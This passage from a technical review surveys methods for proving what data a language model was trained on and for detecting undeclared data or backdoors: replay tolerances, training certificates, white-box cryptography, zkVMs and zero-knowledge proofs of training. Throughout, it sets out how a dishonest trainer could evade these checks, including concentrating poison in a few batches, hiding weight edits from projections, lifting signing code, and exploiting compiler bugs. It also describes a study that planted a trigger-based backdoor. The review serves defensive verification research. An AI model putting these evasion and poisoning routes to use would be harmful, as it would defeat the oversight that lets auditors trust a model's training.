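One set of tests compared an honest segment with segments that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of their data. With only 1% of the data, the verifier's upper bound on skipped documents was low for the honest segment and consistently higher when data was missing, even at 5%. The bound was also tight for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the one with 70 million.

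They also made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones. The validation loss of the blends looked normal, but there was no jump in memorisation of the documents that had supposedly produced them. When a transcript switched from one training run to another halfway through, the weights changed abruptly at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the segments before it.

Added data was harder to catch. The experiments added undeclared text to the first, tenth or last segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more text in the form of code from GitHub. The memorisation test found nothing in either case, because it can only measure the loss on documents the verifier has, and the verifier did not have the added ones. The declared documents were all present and all showed the usual jump.

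Other checks did detect the addition. The weights moved further than usual in the affected segments, and when the verifier replayed those segments, the results differed from the recorded checkpoints by more than hardware noise could cause. In a further test with the 70-million-weight Pythia model, replay also detected an addition of about 3% (one thirty-second). A prover could hide the extra movement by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but would then risk failing the test for skipped documents.

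In the full protocol, the verifier recomputes the seed, checks the starting weights, and runs the tests that need little compute on every segment. It then selects for replay any segment with data in the wrong order, a high upper bound on the amount of skipped data, a sudden change in validation loss, or an unusual movement of the weights. It also selects a few segments at random, because a prover who added data to every segment would lengthen all the weight movements similarly, so none would stand out.

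The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses for four samples, each 1% of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). With 18 segments, replaying just one adds another 5.6%.

Even the 5% addition amounted to some 25 million tokens in a single segment, while a poisoner may need only a few documents. Choi and colleagues say their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so inserted backdoors can escape them, as can small direct changes to the weights. The change can be too small to make a segment look suspicious, and even a replay may not distinguish it from hardware noise.

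### How much fits inside the tolerance

Data forging keeps the true checkpoints but replaces some of the declared batches with others that would have produced nearly the same updates, whereas the 2022 forgeries fabricated the path the weights took during training. The prover can then deny having used certain documents and blame the remaining error on hardware. Earlier studies presented this as a serious threat to any proof of what a model trained on, but did not measure whether the errors looked like hardware noise.

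Suliman and colleagues compared the errors from honest replays and forgeries on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. They replayed honest runs ten times and recorded the largest distance between the original and repeated weights after one step. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on the same kind of chip, this distance was never more than about 10⁻⁶. They then ran the published forging methods. In 32-bit training, when the forger had to replace an entire batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, so a verifier who had measured the honest error would have rejected the forgery immediately.

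The margin was much narrower when the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the model trained in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that makes training faster. Honest errors reached 6 × 10⁻⁴ in this format. Forged errors ranged from no larger than the honest ones to about ten times as large, depending on the example and the stage of training.

This is close to what a poisoner of a language model would want to do. Large language models commonly train in bfloat16 with batches of thousands of documents, so a single document has little influence on an update. A language model may also train on a document only once, whereas an image classifier usually trains on each example many times, and the forger has to succeed every time. But Suliman and colleagues found that examples with a high loss were harder to replace convincingly, and a poisoned document that teaches the model something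 unexpected may well have a high loss when it is first used in training.

The certified seed prevents a prover from choosing the replacement after training, because the new document would change the order of the training data. It does not help if the prover computed the seed from a clean dataset and then trained on different data.

Suliman and colleagues proved that, in simple, fully connected networks, two different training examples cannot give exactly the same update when each is used alone. Different batches of several examples can, and if the examples may contain any numbers, there may be infinitely many batches that give the same update. Real images may contain only certain pixel values, and nobody has an efficient way to find a matching batch that meets this restriction. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one is computationally infeasible but have not proved it.

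A verifier can easily set the wrong tolerance. For example, a verifier with an RTX 4090 graphics card might replay the training of a small digit classifier, find errors of about 10⁻⁸ and set the tolerance there. An honest prover who trained the same model on a Tesla V100 could produce an error of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the tolerance. Raising the tolerance to accept this prover would also let forgeries with larger errors pass.

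### A test that does without the training data

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, wrote that the weakness in replay-based schemes had not been fixed, though they did not discuss Choi and colleagues' tools. Their scheme is meant for ownership disputes. Each claimant hands over the checkpoints and the training program but no data. The verifier creates a small set of artificial images that would move the weights along the path recorded in the checkpoints, trains three new models on them and tests those models on real photographs. The claimant whose record produces the highest accuracy wins.

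The reasoning is that an honest path carries more information about the real training data than a forged one. In tests with three image classifiers and two standard datasets, the honest record beat every forged one by at least 7% when the verifier created the largest number of images, 500 or 1,000 depending on the dataset. But on the simpler dataset, with only 10 or 100 images, at least one forgery beat the honest record in every test that gave a result.

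This settles who trained a model but not what data they used. A company that had poisoned its own model would win the dispute, because it did train the model. Chang and colleagues also left large language models for future work. Keeping replay but removing the tolerance is a more promising way to link data to weights.

### Making replay exact

If an honest replay reproduced every bit of the weights, the verifier could compare hashes. A single undeclared document in a replayed segment would then almost certainly change the hash, however little it moved the weights. This is already possible on a single type of chip. Using deterministic settings, Suliman and colleagues got no error when they replayed a run on the same kind of GPU, but the error returned when they switched to a different kind.

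*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get the same results from different GPUs. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers but rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them, except when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

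The same thing happens when rounding to whole numbers. Suppose the trainer's chip gets 3.4999 and the auditor's gets 3.5001. The trainer rounds to 3 and the auditor to 4, and the two runs diverge. The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding decisions. Here the log entry is "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 3.

The auditor must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both should end up with 3, the trainer by rounding up and the auditor by rounding down. If the auditor copied the trainer and rounded up, it would get 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks all others "ignore".

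The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, when training a 23-million-weight image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning a 117-million-weight GPT-2 model. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The main drawback is the size of the log, because the trainer cannot tell which few entries the auditor will need and so has to keep them all. For GPT-2, trained on only 512 tokens per step, the compressed log took up 20 megabytes per step. Saving the full weights at every step would have taken more than 140 times as much space. Open-1B used about 4.7 million tokens per step. If the log grew in proportion to the number of tokens, it would take up some 180 gigabytes per step and about 15 petabytes over Open-1B's whole run, even before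 allowing for the larger model. Donaghy and colleagues' fixed order of addition needs no such log, but it slows training much more.

A dishonest trainer could falsify some of the log entries. Someone who knew which GPU the auditor would use could find the values near a halfway point, try different combinations of roundings and keep the model they liked best. Srivastava and colleagues answer that there are few such values. That is true of a single step, but a run has many steps, and just 20 choices allow about a million combinations. Their stronger answer is that every one of these models still comes from the declared data and settings, and that these rounding differences change a model less than a different data order would. The trainer can therefore select a version they slightly prefer but cannot build in an arbitrary backdoor.

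Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. In the procedure that Srivastava and colleagues adapt, an auditor repeats the whole run, and the auditor and the trainer each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree by comparing hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's, with a hash for every step, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the step that produced that checkpoint to see who is right. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash loses the dispute.

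One honest auditor is enough to expose a false record, but that auditor has to repeat the whole training run. Confirming the verdict then takes little computation.

Researchers still disagree about how practical exact replay is. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a scheme for checking outsourced training, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in software optimised for speed. Its scheme instead compares gradients, the directions in which each batch pushes the weights, within a measured tolerance. Five months later, Xia and colleagues reported exactly reproducing 2,100 fine-tuning steps in bfloat16 on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so the result does not show that exact replay would work when training all the weights of a model that size.

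Besides the weights, the checkpoints had to contain the running averages used by the update rule, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, a replay can start from the right weights and still diverge from the original run.

Exact replay gives a definite answer only for the steps that somebody repeats. If one of 200 steps is bad, a random sample of ten will include it only 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma try to improve these odds by combining occasional replay with fast fingerprints of the model's behaviour.

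## Certificates produced while the model trains

A replay starts from a saved state. With the common update rule AdamW, that state contains three numbers per weight: the weight itself and two running averages. At four bytes per number, each saved state of a model with 2 billion weights takes up about 24 gigabytes (2 × 10⁹ × 3 × 4 bytes). Saving the state at every step for 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about 430 terabytes. Open-1B has slightly fewer weights, but saving its state at all 80,957 steps would have taken about 1.6 petabytes.

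Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps and recorded a hash of the state at every step. An auditor who wants to check a step late in one of these intervals may have to repeat up to 99 earlier steps first. Each hash took about six seconds, because the software first had to move the state out of the GPUs. Hashing took up 4.9% of the running time on one machine and 21.4% on six, since the extra machines sped up the training but not the hashing.

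Liu and Sharma avoid the storage problem by replaying steps during training, while the state is still in memory. A program that runs alongside the training takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update, picks a few updates at random and repeats them immediately. It then discards the state and keeps only a signed record called the certificate. A verifier can check the certificate on a single processor core without repeating any training.

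### Building the record

The certificate opens with a hash of the starting weights and running averages, a hash of the program that performs each update, and a random number that is valid for this run only. The two main training frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, can export an update as a self-contained compiled program, which the prover hashes. The prover also measures the program's size, because without a size limit a trainer could hide text inside it without declaring that text as data.

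Each update then adds a record, in this order:

1. The prover records fingerprints of the weights, the running averages and the batch.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the prover records fingerprints of the new weights and running averages.
3. The prover computes a number between 0 and 1 from a hash of these entries and the previous record. If the number is no higher than p (0.01 in the main tests), the prover checks the update.
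4. To check an update, the prover restores the earlier state, runs the hashed program on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. If the trainer wants to publish a checkpoint, the prover records its full hash and the values of a few randomly chosen weights.

The trainer commits to the result in step 2, before learning in step 3 whether the prover will check it. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so altering a record breaks the chain from there on. The prover signs each record with a new key, derives the next key from the current one and discards the old key. Someone who stole a key halfway through the run could therefore forge later records but not rewrite earlier ones.

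The prover must keep the old state until it knows whether it will select the step. It copies the running averages to the computer's ordinary memory during the update and deletes the copy if it does not select the step. It does not need to copy the old weights because it can recover them by subtracting the update from the new weights.

The prover can save more time by copying less often and replaying a few extra steps when necessary. Suppose copying takes a tenth as long as a training step, and training pauses during each copy. Copying at every step then adds 10% to the training time. Copying at every fifth step adds 2%, and at p = 0.01 the extra replays add about another 2%.

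### A small projection of the weights

The fingerprint of the weights is a projection, which reduces each row of weights to a few sums. For example, a row of four weights, (2, 4, 6, 8), can be projected onto a fixed direction, (½, ½, ½, ½), by multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding the products, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If someone raises one weight by 0.2, the sum becomes 10.1. If they also lower another weight by 0.2, the sum returns to 10 and the projection doesn't show the change.

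Real projections use many random directions. For a weight matrix θ, the prover computes

r = θQ

where the columns of Q are l fixed directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The prover then hashes r. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves r the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. The example has one direction, so the smallest hidden change alters two weights. If a matrix has 2,048 columns and l is 1% of that, rounded up to 21, a hidden change has to alter at least 22 weights per row.

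To fingerprint the running averages, the prover scrambles them with secret random numbers and adds up the results. Two different sets of averages have at most an even chance of giving the same sum in each round, so the chance that they match in all 20 rounds is below one in a million. The prover then throws the secret numbers away. The weights need a different method, because a verifier must be able to fingerprint a published model again later.

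An ordinary hash of all the weights would also meet that need and would catch every change, however well hidden. The obstacle is the overhead that Donaghy and colleagues measured, but they expect hashing on the GPUs to remove nearly all of it. If that works, there will be much less reason to use a projection.

### Hashes of each batch

The prover computes a secure hash of each whole batch and a quick "rolling" hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in it, where L is fixed in advance. Suppose L is three and a text consists of tokens 4, 7, 2 and 5. With base 10, the first rolling hash is 472. To get the next one, the prover drops the 4, shifts the remaining digits to the left and adds the 5, which gives 725. The real version uses a larger base and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

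A verifier who has a document can compute the same hashes and look for them in the certificate. Adding a full stop to the document changes only the hashes of the windows that contain it, so the rest still match, whereas the same edit would hide the match if whole documents were hashed. The method still misses thoroughly reworded documents and any passage shorter than L tokens.

### What the verifier can conclude

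At the end, the verifier checks that the signatures come from a known version of the prover and that the chain has no gaps, meaning that the fingerprints after each update equal those before the next one. It also checks that the random selection followed the rule and that every replay agreed with the record. Finally, it computes the projection and the full hash of the published weights and checks that both appear in the certificate. A model edited after training, as PoisonGPT was, would fail this last check.

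How much the certificate proves about the data depends on what the trainer publishes. If the data is open, the verifier can hash the declared batches and compare them with the recorded ones. Any recorded batch without a match is undeclared data. If only the weights are open, the verifier can still search the record for documents they already have. Liu and Sharma are thinking of benchmark questions, since training on them would make a model's scores misleadingly high.

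This difference is important for detecting poisoning. Without the data, a verifier can rule out a copy of a known poisoned document, but can't distinguish an unknown poisoned document from a harmless private one, because neither document's hashes match any the verifier has. With or without the data, only the random replays tie the recorded batches to the weights.

The certificate guarantees nothing about the starting weights. Liu and Sharma did not restrict them, so that the method would also work for fine-tuning. They assume that a verifier who has the starting weights could tell by inspection whether those weights held a lot of hidden information. That is optimistic, because people can learn very little from inspecting weights. A backdoor already present in the base model would pass every check. For a run that starts from scratch, Choi and colleagues' certified seed would solve this problem.

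### The tests

Liu and Sharma tested the method on GPT-type models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. For the largest model, split across two GPUs, checking 1% of the steps multiplied training time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. The prover does much of its copying while the GPUs that share a model wait for each other.

These measurements cover about 100 million tokens, while a full run for a model of this size might use 40 billion. There is no obvious reason for the method's overhead to grow later in a run, but the tests did not cover weeks of training on hundreds of GPUs.

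Replays need to match only on the machine that did the training, so the method avoids most of the hardware noise that outside auditors face. However, Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 13% to 50% when fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, nearly all of it from the deterministic settings that make training repeatable. Hashing and recording each step added less than 1%.

To test detection, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences without declaring it. The method checked 1% of the steps and caught all three kinds of tampering almost every time when the amount of tampering was in the range that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test was again unreliable at detecting added data. A method that saves the full state at every step and replays a sample was much slower.

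Another experiment took the attacker's side. The directions in Q are public, so a trainer could finish an honest run and then look for a change to the weights that the projection misses. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights. They pushed its output on one small set of texts as far as possible from the original while keeping its output on another set the same, and penalised any change in the projection. They also stripped from each update Δ the part that the projection can see:

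Δ_hidden = Δ(I − QQᵀ)

The projection detected the attack in every result Liu and Sharma plotted, with a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. However, Δ_hidden times Q is exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic the projection would not have changed. Rounding error presumably revealed the attack, and an attacker who calculated more precisely might leave less of it. Liu and Sharma claim security only against "trivial" attacks of this type. This weakness hardly matters for a change made after training, because the full hash of the checkpoint would expose it anyway, but it matters more for a change made during an update.

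### The odds of catching a bad step

If the prover checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, a single bad step escapes with probability 1 − p. All of k bad steps escape with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

| Bad steps (k) | Chance of detection at p = 1% | Chance of detection at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 91.9% | over 99.9% |
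| 459 | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

The formula depends on the number of bad steps, not the length of the run, and the prover gets only one chance at each bad step. Xia and colleagues point out that a later step that starts from corrupted weights can still follow the rules perfectly, so checking it does not reveal the corruption.

Liu and Sharma spread their undeclared data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for the defender. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random across a run as long as Open-1B's, nearly all of them land in different batches, and the prover catches at least one of those batches about 92% of the time. But a dishonest trainer chooses the contents of each batch and has a strong incentive to put all the poison into a few, where it is less likely to be caught.

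Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. After four such batches, the model reliably switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another run, they inserted five poisoned batches about 1,000 steps before the end of a 143,000-step schedule. The clean training that followed weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. At p = 1%, the prover would catch at least one bad step 3.9% of the time if there were four, and 4.9% of the time if there were five.

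An attack needs more poison when it is concentrated in a few batches. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four poisoned batches contained about 4,100, far more than an attack spread over the run needs. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, however much poison each update contains. They also expect real attacks to pack poison less densely. That is reasonable for their attacker, who might plant pages on the web but can't control how the trainer groups them. But those pages would be part of the declared data, so replay would not detect them. Replay is meant to catch a trainer or insider, who can fill a batch with whatever they like.

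To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of four bad steps, the prover would have to check 68% of all steps, which adds about two thirds to the computation. Adding the guided checks that Xia and colleagues use would improve detection with less computation, since a batch full of strange text may well stand out.

The formula also assumes that checking a bad step always exposes it. That is true of undeclared data in almost every case, because training on it changes AdamW's running averages, and a replay compares all of these. A trainer could instead alter only the weights, in a way that the projection misses. The replay then relies on comparing a single randomly chosen weight. If the edit changes G of the model's N weights, the chance of catching it is

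p × G / N

If the edit changes all 4.2 million weights of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix in a model with 2.02 billion weights, the prover would catch it about once in 48,000 attempts. For the smallest possible hidden change, 22 weights, the chance is about one in 9 billion. This is why the formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* is much weaker than the detection rates in its experiments. The replay has already recomputed every weight, so comparing all of them, with a small allowance for rounding, would remove most of this weakness. Doing this on 1% of the steps should add little overhead.

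A trainer might also restart training until no check hits a bad step. Liu and Sharma say this would take about 100 full training runs on average, but that is true only for an attack with about 459 bad steps. With 250 it would take about 12 runs, and with four the first attempt would usually succeed. Their formal rules treat an abandoned run as a failure, which is better protection but would be hard to apply strictly, because large runs also stop for innocent reasons. Open-1B's training, for example, lost almost two days to failures and other engineering problems.

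### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

The prover's program chooses the steps, compares the results and signs the record on the trainer's computer. If the trainer could extract the signing key, they could sign any record. They could also run the program on invented inputs without extracting the key, an attack cryptographers call code lifting.

Liu and Sharma try to prevent both with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that even someone who can watch every instruction should not be able to find the key inside it. They describe its security as an engineering assumption.

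Such programs have a poor record. The WhibOx contest invites designers to submit programs with a hidden key and attackers to extract it. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (2020) reports that attackers recovered the key of every entry in the 2017 and 2019 contests within a few days to several weeks. The entries used AES, the standard encryption method. Goubin, Paillier and colleagues (2018) reported that every practical white-box design for AES published by then was vulnerable.

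The 2021 contest moved on to programs that produce digital signatures, which is closer to what a certificate needs. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) reports that no entry went unbroken for longer than about two days. In the fourth contest, the top attacking team, mostly from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, had 46 successful breaks (WhibOx, 2024). The two best attackers' scores exactly match those of the two best designers, which suggests that even the winning designs were broken.

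Liu and Sharma tested their own program only lightly. They gave the AI model Kimi K3 a copy and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a professional audit. Skilled people sometimes needed weeks to break contest entries, so one model's failure over eight hours is weak evidence that the program is secure.

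The trainer could also bypass the key. The prover runs in the same Python process as the trainer's own code, which could try to replace the prover's functions while they run. Liu and Sharma hash these functions, freeze the libraries they use and forbid risky operations, but call this a best effort. They also assume that the trainer has only an ordinary user's control over the training process. A company that owns its servers also controls the operating system and the GPU drivers, and could change the information the prover receives.

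The certificate is therefore more convincing when it comes from someone who rents a computer that another party manages, or from a researcher with little to gain by cheating. Liu and Sharma mainly have such researchers in mind, as they built the system for a public leaderboard of research models.

Xia and colleagues' method does not require a trusted program on the trainer's machine, because the auditor replays the selected steps elsewhere. But the trainer has to save checkpoints and show the auditor the model and the selected batches.

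### A provable virtual machine

Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a stronger alternative, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly. The zkVM builds this proof from a record of every instruction and memory access, and anyone can check it against the program's identity and public output. The trainer's machine needs no secret key to vouch for the program, so there is no key to extract. In practice, Liu and Sharma used the obfuscated program because it is faster.

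A zkVM can still have bugs. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs in *Arguzz* and found eleven bugs in three of them. One bug was in RISC Zero, the example that Liu and Sharma cite. Earlier audits had missed it, and its finders received a $50,000 bounty. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) describes a bug that could make another zkVM, SP1, stop a program halfway and still produce a proof that passed verification. SP1's developers have since fixed it.

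A subtler problem is that the proof covers the compiled program, not the source code that people review. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) collected 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could make a program give a wrong output on SP1. Existing programs rarely ran into these bugs by accident. But for about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote harmless-looking changes that exposed a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. In four cases the program produced a wrong output, which the zkVM would still have proved. Anyone using a zkVM for training certificates would also have to track known compiler bugs.

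A zkVM is a better foundation than a signing key hidden in software, because developers can find and fix bugs like these one at a time, whereas nobody has yet shown how to hide a key in software reliably. However, a zkVM proves only what the program did with its inputs. If only the prover's hashing and comparing run inside the zkVM, a trainer could supply invented weights and invented replay results, and the zkVM would correctly prove that the program had hashed and compared them.

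Ruling this out would require running the replayed training step inside the zkVM as well. SP1 has no instructions for floating-point numbers, the kind used in training, so software would have to emulate each calculation with several simpler instructions. The computation needed for a proof grows with the number of instructions, and a single training step for a model with 2 billion weights involves many trillions of calculations.

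## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Running a full training step inside a zkVM is so hard that researchers have designed proofs specifically for training. Garg, Goel and colleagues formulated the idea in 2023 in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. They noted that general-purpose proof systems would take far too long, but their own protocol covered only very simple models such as logistic regression.

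### What the proof establishes

The trainer publishes a description of the training procedure P and commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. The proof then establishes that the trainer knows a dataset D and weights W₀ and W_T that match the commitments and satisfy

W_T = P(W₀, D)

The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights. If the trainer used an undeclared batch or edited the weights later, the equation would no longer hold. The proof covers every update, so a single bad one has practically no chance of going undetected, whereas random checks could miss it. The verifier also doesn't have to trust any program on the trainer's machine.

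Like Liu and Sharma's certificate, the proof does not show that the starting weights were free of backdoors. The verifier still needs to know that those weights came from a trusted public model or a certified seed.

### Proving one update

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes VFT, a system for proving LoRA fine-tuning. Before training, the trainer hashes each example with its label, source, licence and processing history, and puts the hashes into a Merkle tree. The trainer also commits to the starting model and the settings, and can deposit all the commitments with a third party.

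For each update, the trainer first proves that the batch came from the committed data. Usually a published seed determines which examples to use, so anyone can recompute the choice. If the choice has to stay secret, the trainer instead proves that every example in the batch is in the tree, without revealing which examples it used. This added about 6% to the proving time.

The trainer then has to prove the arithmetic of the update. The forward pass computes the model's predictions, the backward pass works out how each weight affected the loss, and the optimiser step changes the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x. The weight is 3, the batch contains one example with x = 2 and correct answer y = 10, the loss is the squared error, and the learning rate is 1/16. The update then consists of four equations:

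prediction: p = w × x = 6

error: e = p − y = −4

gradient: g = 2 × e × x = −16

new weight: 16w′ = 16w − g = 64, so w′ = 4

The trainer proves that all four equations hold and that w, x, y and w′ match the commitments. If the trainer had secretly used 14 as the correct answer, the new weight would be 5. The left side of the last equation would then be 80, but the right side, computed from the declared data, would still be 64.

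A real update involves a huge number of these equations, most of them from multiplying matrices. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and many proof systems check these sums with the sumcheck protocol. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the prover responds, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false total is overwhelmingly likely to fail the check.

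Each step proof also contains commitments to the weights before and after the update. Folding combines two neighbouring proofs into one, which confirms that both are valid and that the second update started from the weights the first produced. Fourteen rounds of folding reduce 10,000 proofs to one. Akgül and colleagues report that this took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

### Why proving is so slow

Most proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Training uses fractions, so the prover converts them to fixed-point numbers. If the scale is 1,000, then 0.123 becomes 123 and 0.456 becomes 456. Their product is 56,088. To return to the original scale, the prover has to divide this by 1,000 and round the result to 56, then prove that it rounded correctly.

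Training needs high precision because it adds up many tiny changes. VFT keeps 14 binary places by default, so the smallest positive number it can represent is about 0.00006. AdamW tracks an average of squared gradients, and the square of a gradient of 0.001 is 0.000001, which would round to zero. Twenty binary places would be just enough to preserve it, but using that many increased VFT's proving time by about 12%.

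Exponentials, square roots and other non-linear functions are also difficult to handle, because proof systems work most naturally with addition and multiplication. The usual solution is a public table that lists each allowed input with its output. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table. For a function of one 16-bit number, the table needs 65,536 rows.

The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one LoRA update to a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

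Xia and colleagues timed each part of the proving process and found no single bottleneck. VeriLoRA, a system for proving LoRA updates, took about 11.5 seconds to prove that the values used matched the committed weights, regardless of the text's length. The same check for intermediate results took 6 seconds for 64 tokens of text and 55 seconds for 2,048. They also made four engineering changes to zkLLM, which proves that an answer came from a given model. Some changes saved time and others added time, and the total fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Speeding up one operation, as most specialised chips do, will therefore not be enough.

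### How the systems compare

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. It could prove different layers and training steps in parallel, although training itself has to run in order. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which extends its proof after every update and keeps it the same size however long training lasts. VeriLoRA followed in 2026.

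| System | Model | Proving time per update | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier with 10 million weights, 16 images per update | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| VFT, by Akgül and colleagues | LoRA on a model of unreported size | 17 to 31 seconds | 4.1 MB | 0.18 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, measured by Xia and colleagues | LoRA on models with 7 and 13 billion weights | 38 to 327 seconds | – | 12 to 47 seconds |

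The proof sizes and checking times for Kaizen and VFT are for a whole training run, while VeriLoRA's checking time is for one update. Checking takes so little computation that almost anyone with a computer can do it, so the main obstacle is the amount of computation the trainer has to do.

LoRA leaves nearly all of the billions of weights in VeriLoRA's models unchanged, so VeriLoRA's advantage over Kaizen in scalability is smaller than it appears in the table. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical LoRA setting trains 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768 numbers, 128 times fewer than the full matrix has. Even so, proving an update to the 7-billion-weight model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the update itself. At 2,048 tokens per update, proving a modest run of 1,000 updates would take about 70 hours on one GPU.

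VFT's figures need more caution. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is unclear whether VFT is faster than VeriLoRA. The reported total of 10,000 updates is also puzzling, because one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125.

A more serious concern is that VFT accepts any number within a tolerance of its expected value. Part of this tolerance, 0.003 by default, allows for error in one of the non-linear functions. AdamW often changes a weight by less than 0.003 in one update, so if the tolerance applied directly to the weights, as the description suggests, a trainer could steer them almost freely. The actual check may be stricter, since the proofs failed when Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate or one of AdamW's constants.

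### From ten million weights to a trillion

A simple extrapolation shows how hard it would be to prove every update of a very large model. Assume that one update takes one second to prove for a model with 10 million weights, and that the time grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the time would be

1 second × (10¹² / 10⁷) = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours per update

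Proving 100,000 updates would take one machine about 317 years. But the updates can be proved in parallel, so 10,000 machines would need about 12 days. A very large company might be able to afford that.

The one-second starting point is an assumption, and Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one update to a model of that size. At that rate, a single update to the trillion-weight model would take nearly three years to prove, and 10,000 machines would need about 29 years for the whole run. Kaizen also used only 16 images per update, whereas Open-1B used about 4.7 million tokens. Better proof systems and hardware would help, but they would have to make up for the larger batches as well as the larger model.

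### The case for frontier scale

Shavit considered these proofs impractical for models with billions of weights, and Baker and colleagues later estimated that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this is a limitation of existing methods and that a different design could work within about three years. Their design would prove randomly chosen parts of the training run instead of all of it. They mainly want to help governments verify how much computing power a developer used.

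The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and training description in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Independent devices would record the network traffic between the machines, so the trainer could not invent a record of training that never happened. An auditor would then pick a training step and some random entries in its matrices. The trainer would repeat that step on ordinary GPUs, and a zkVM would prove that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs.

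The zkVM would have special circuits that reproduce the GPUs' rounding, so the proof would cover the calculation the GPUs performed and not a fixed-point version of it. Reproducing the rounding rules out a well-known shortcut for checking that a matrix C is the product of A and B, in which the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. With rounded numbers, A(Br) and Cr can differ even when C is correct, because the additions are done in a different order on each side. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is part of a theoretical effort to make proofs work with approximate arithmetic.

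Without this shortcut, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries per matrix. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full audit of one step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They suggest auditing a 100,000-step run with ten such audits and many smaller checks, which would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Changes to the training itself, mostly to make calculations repeatable, would add another 2% to 10%.

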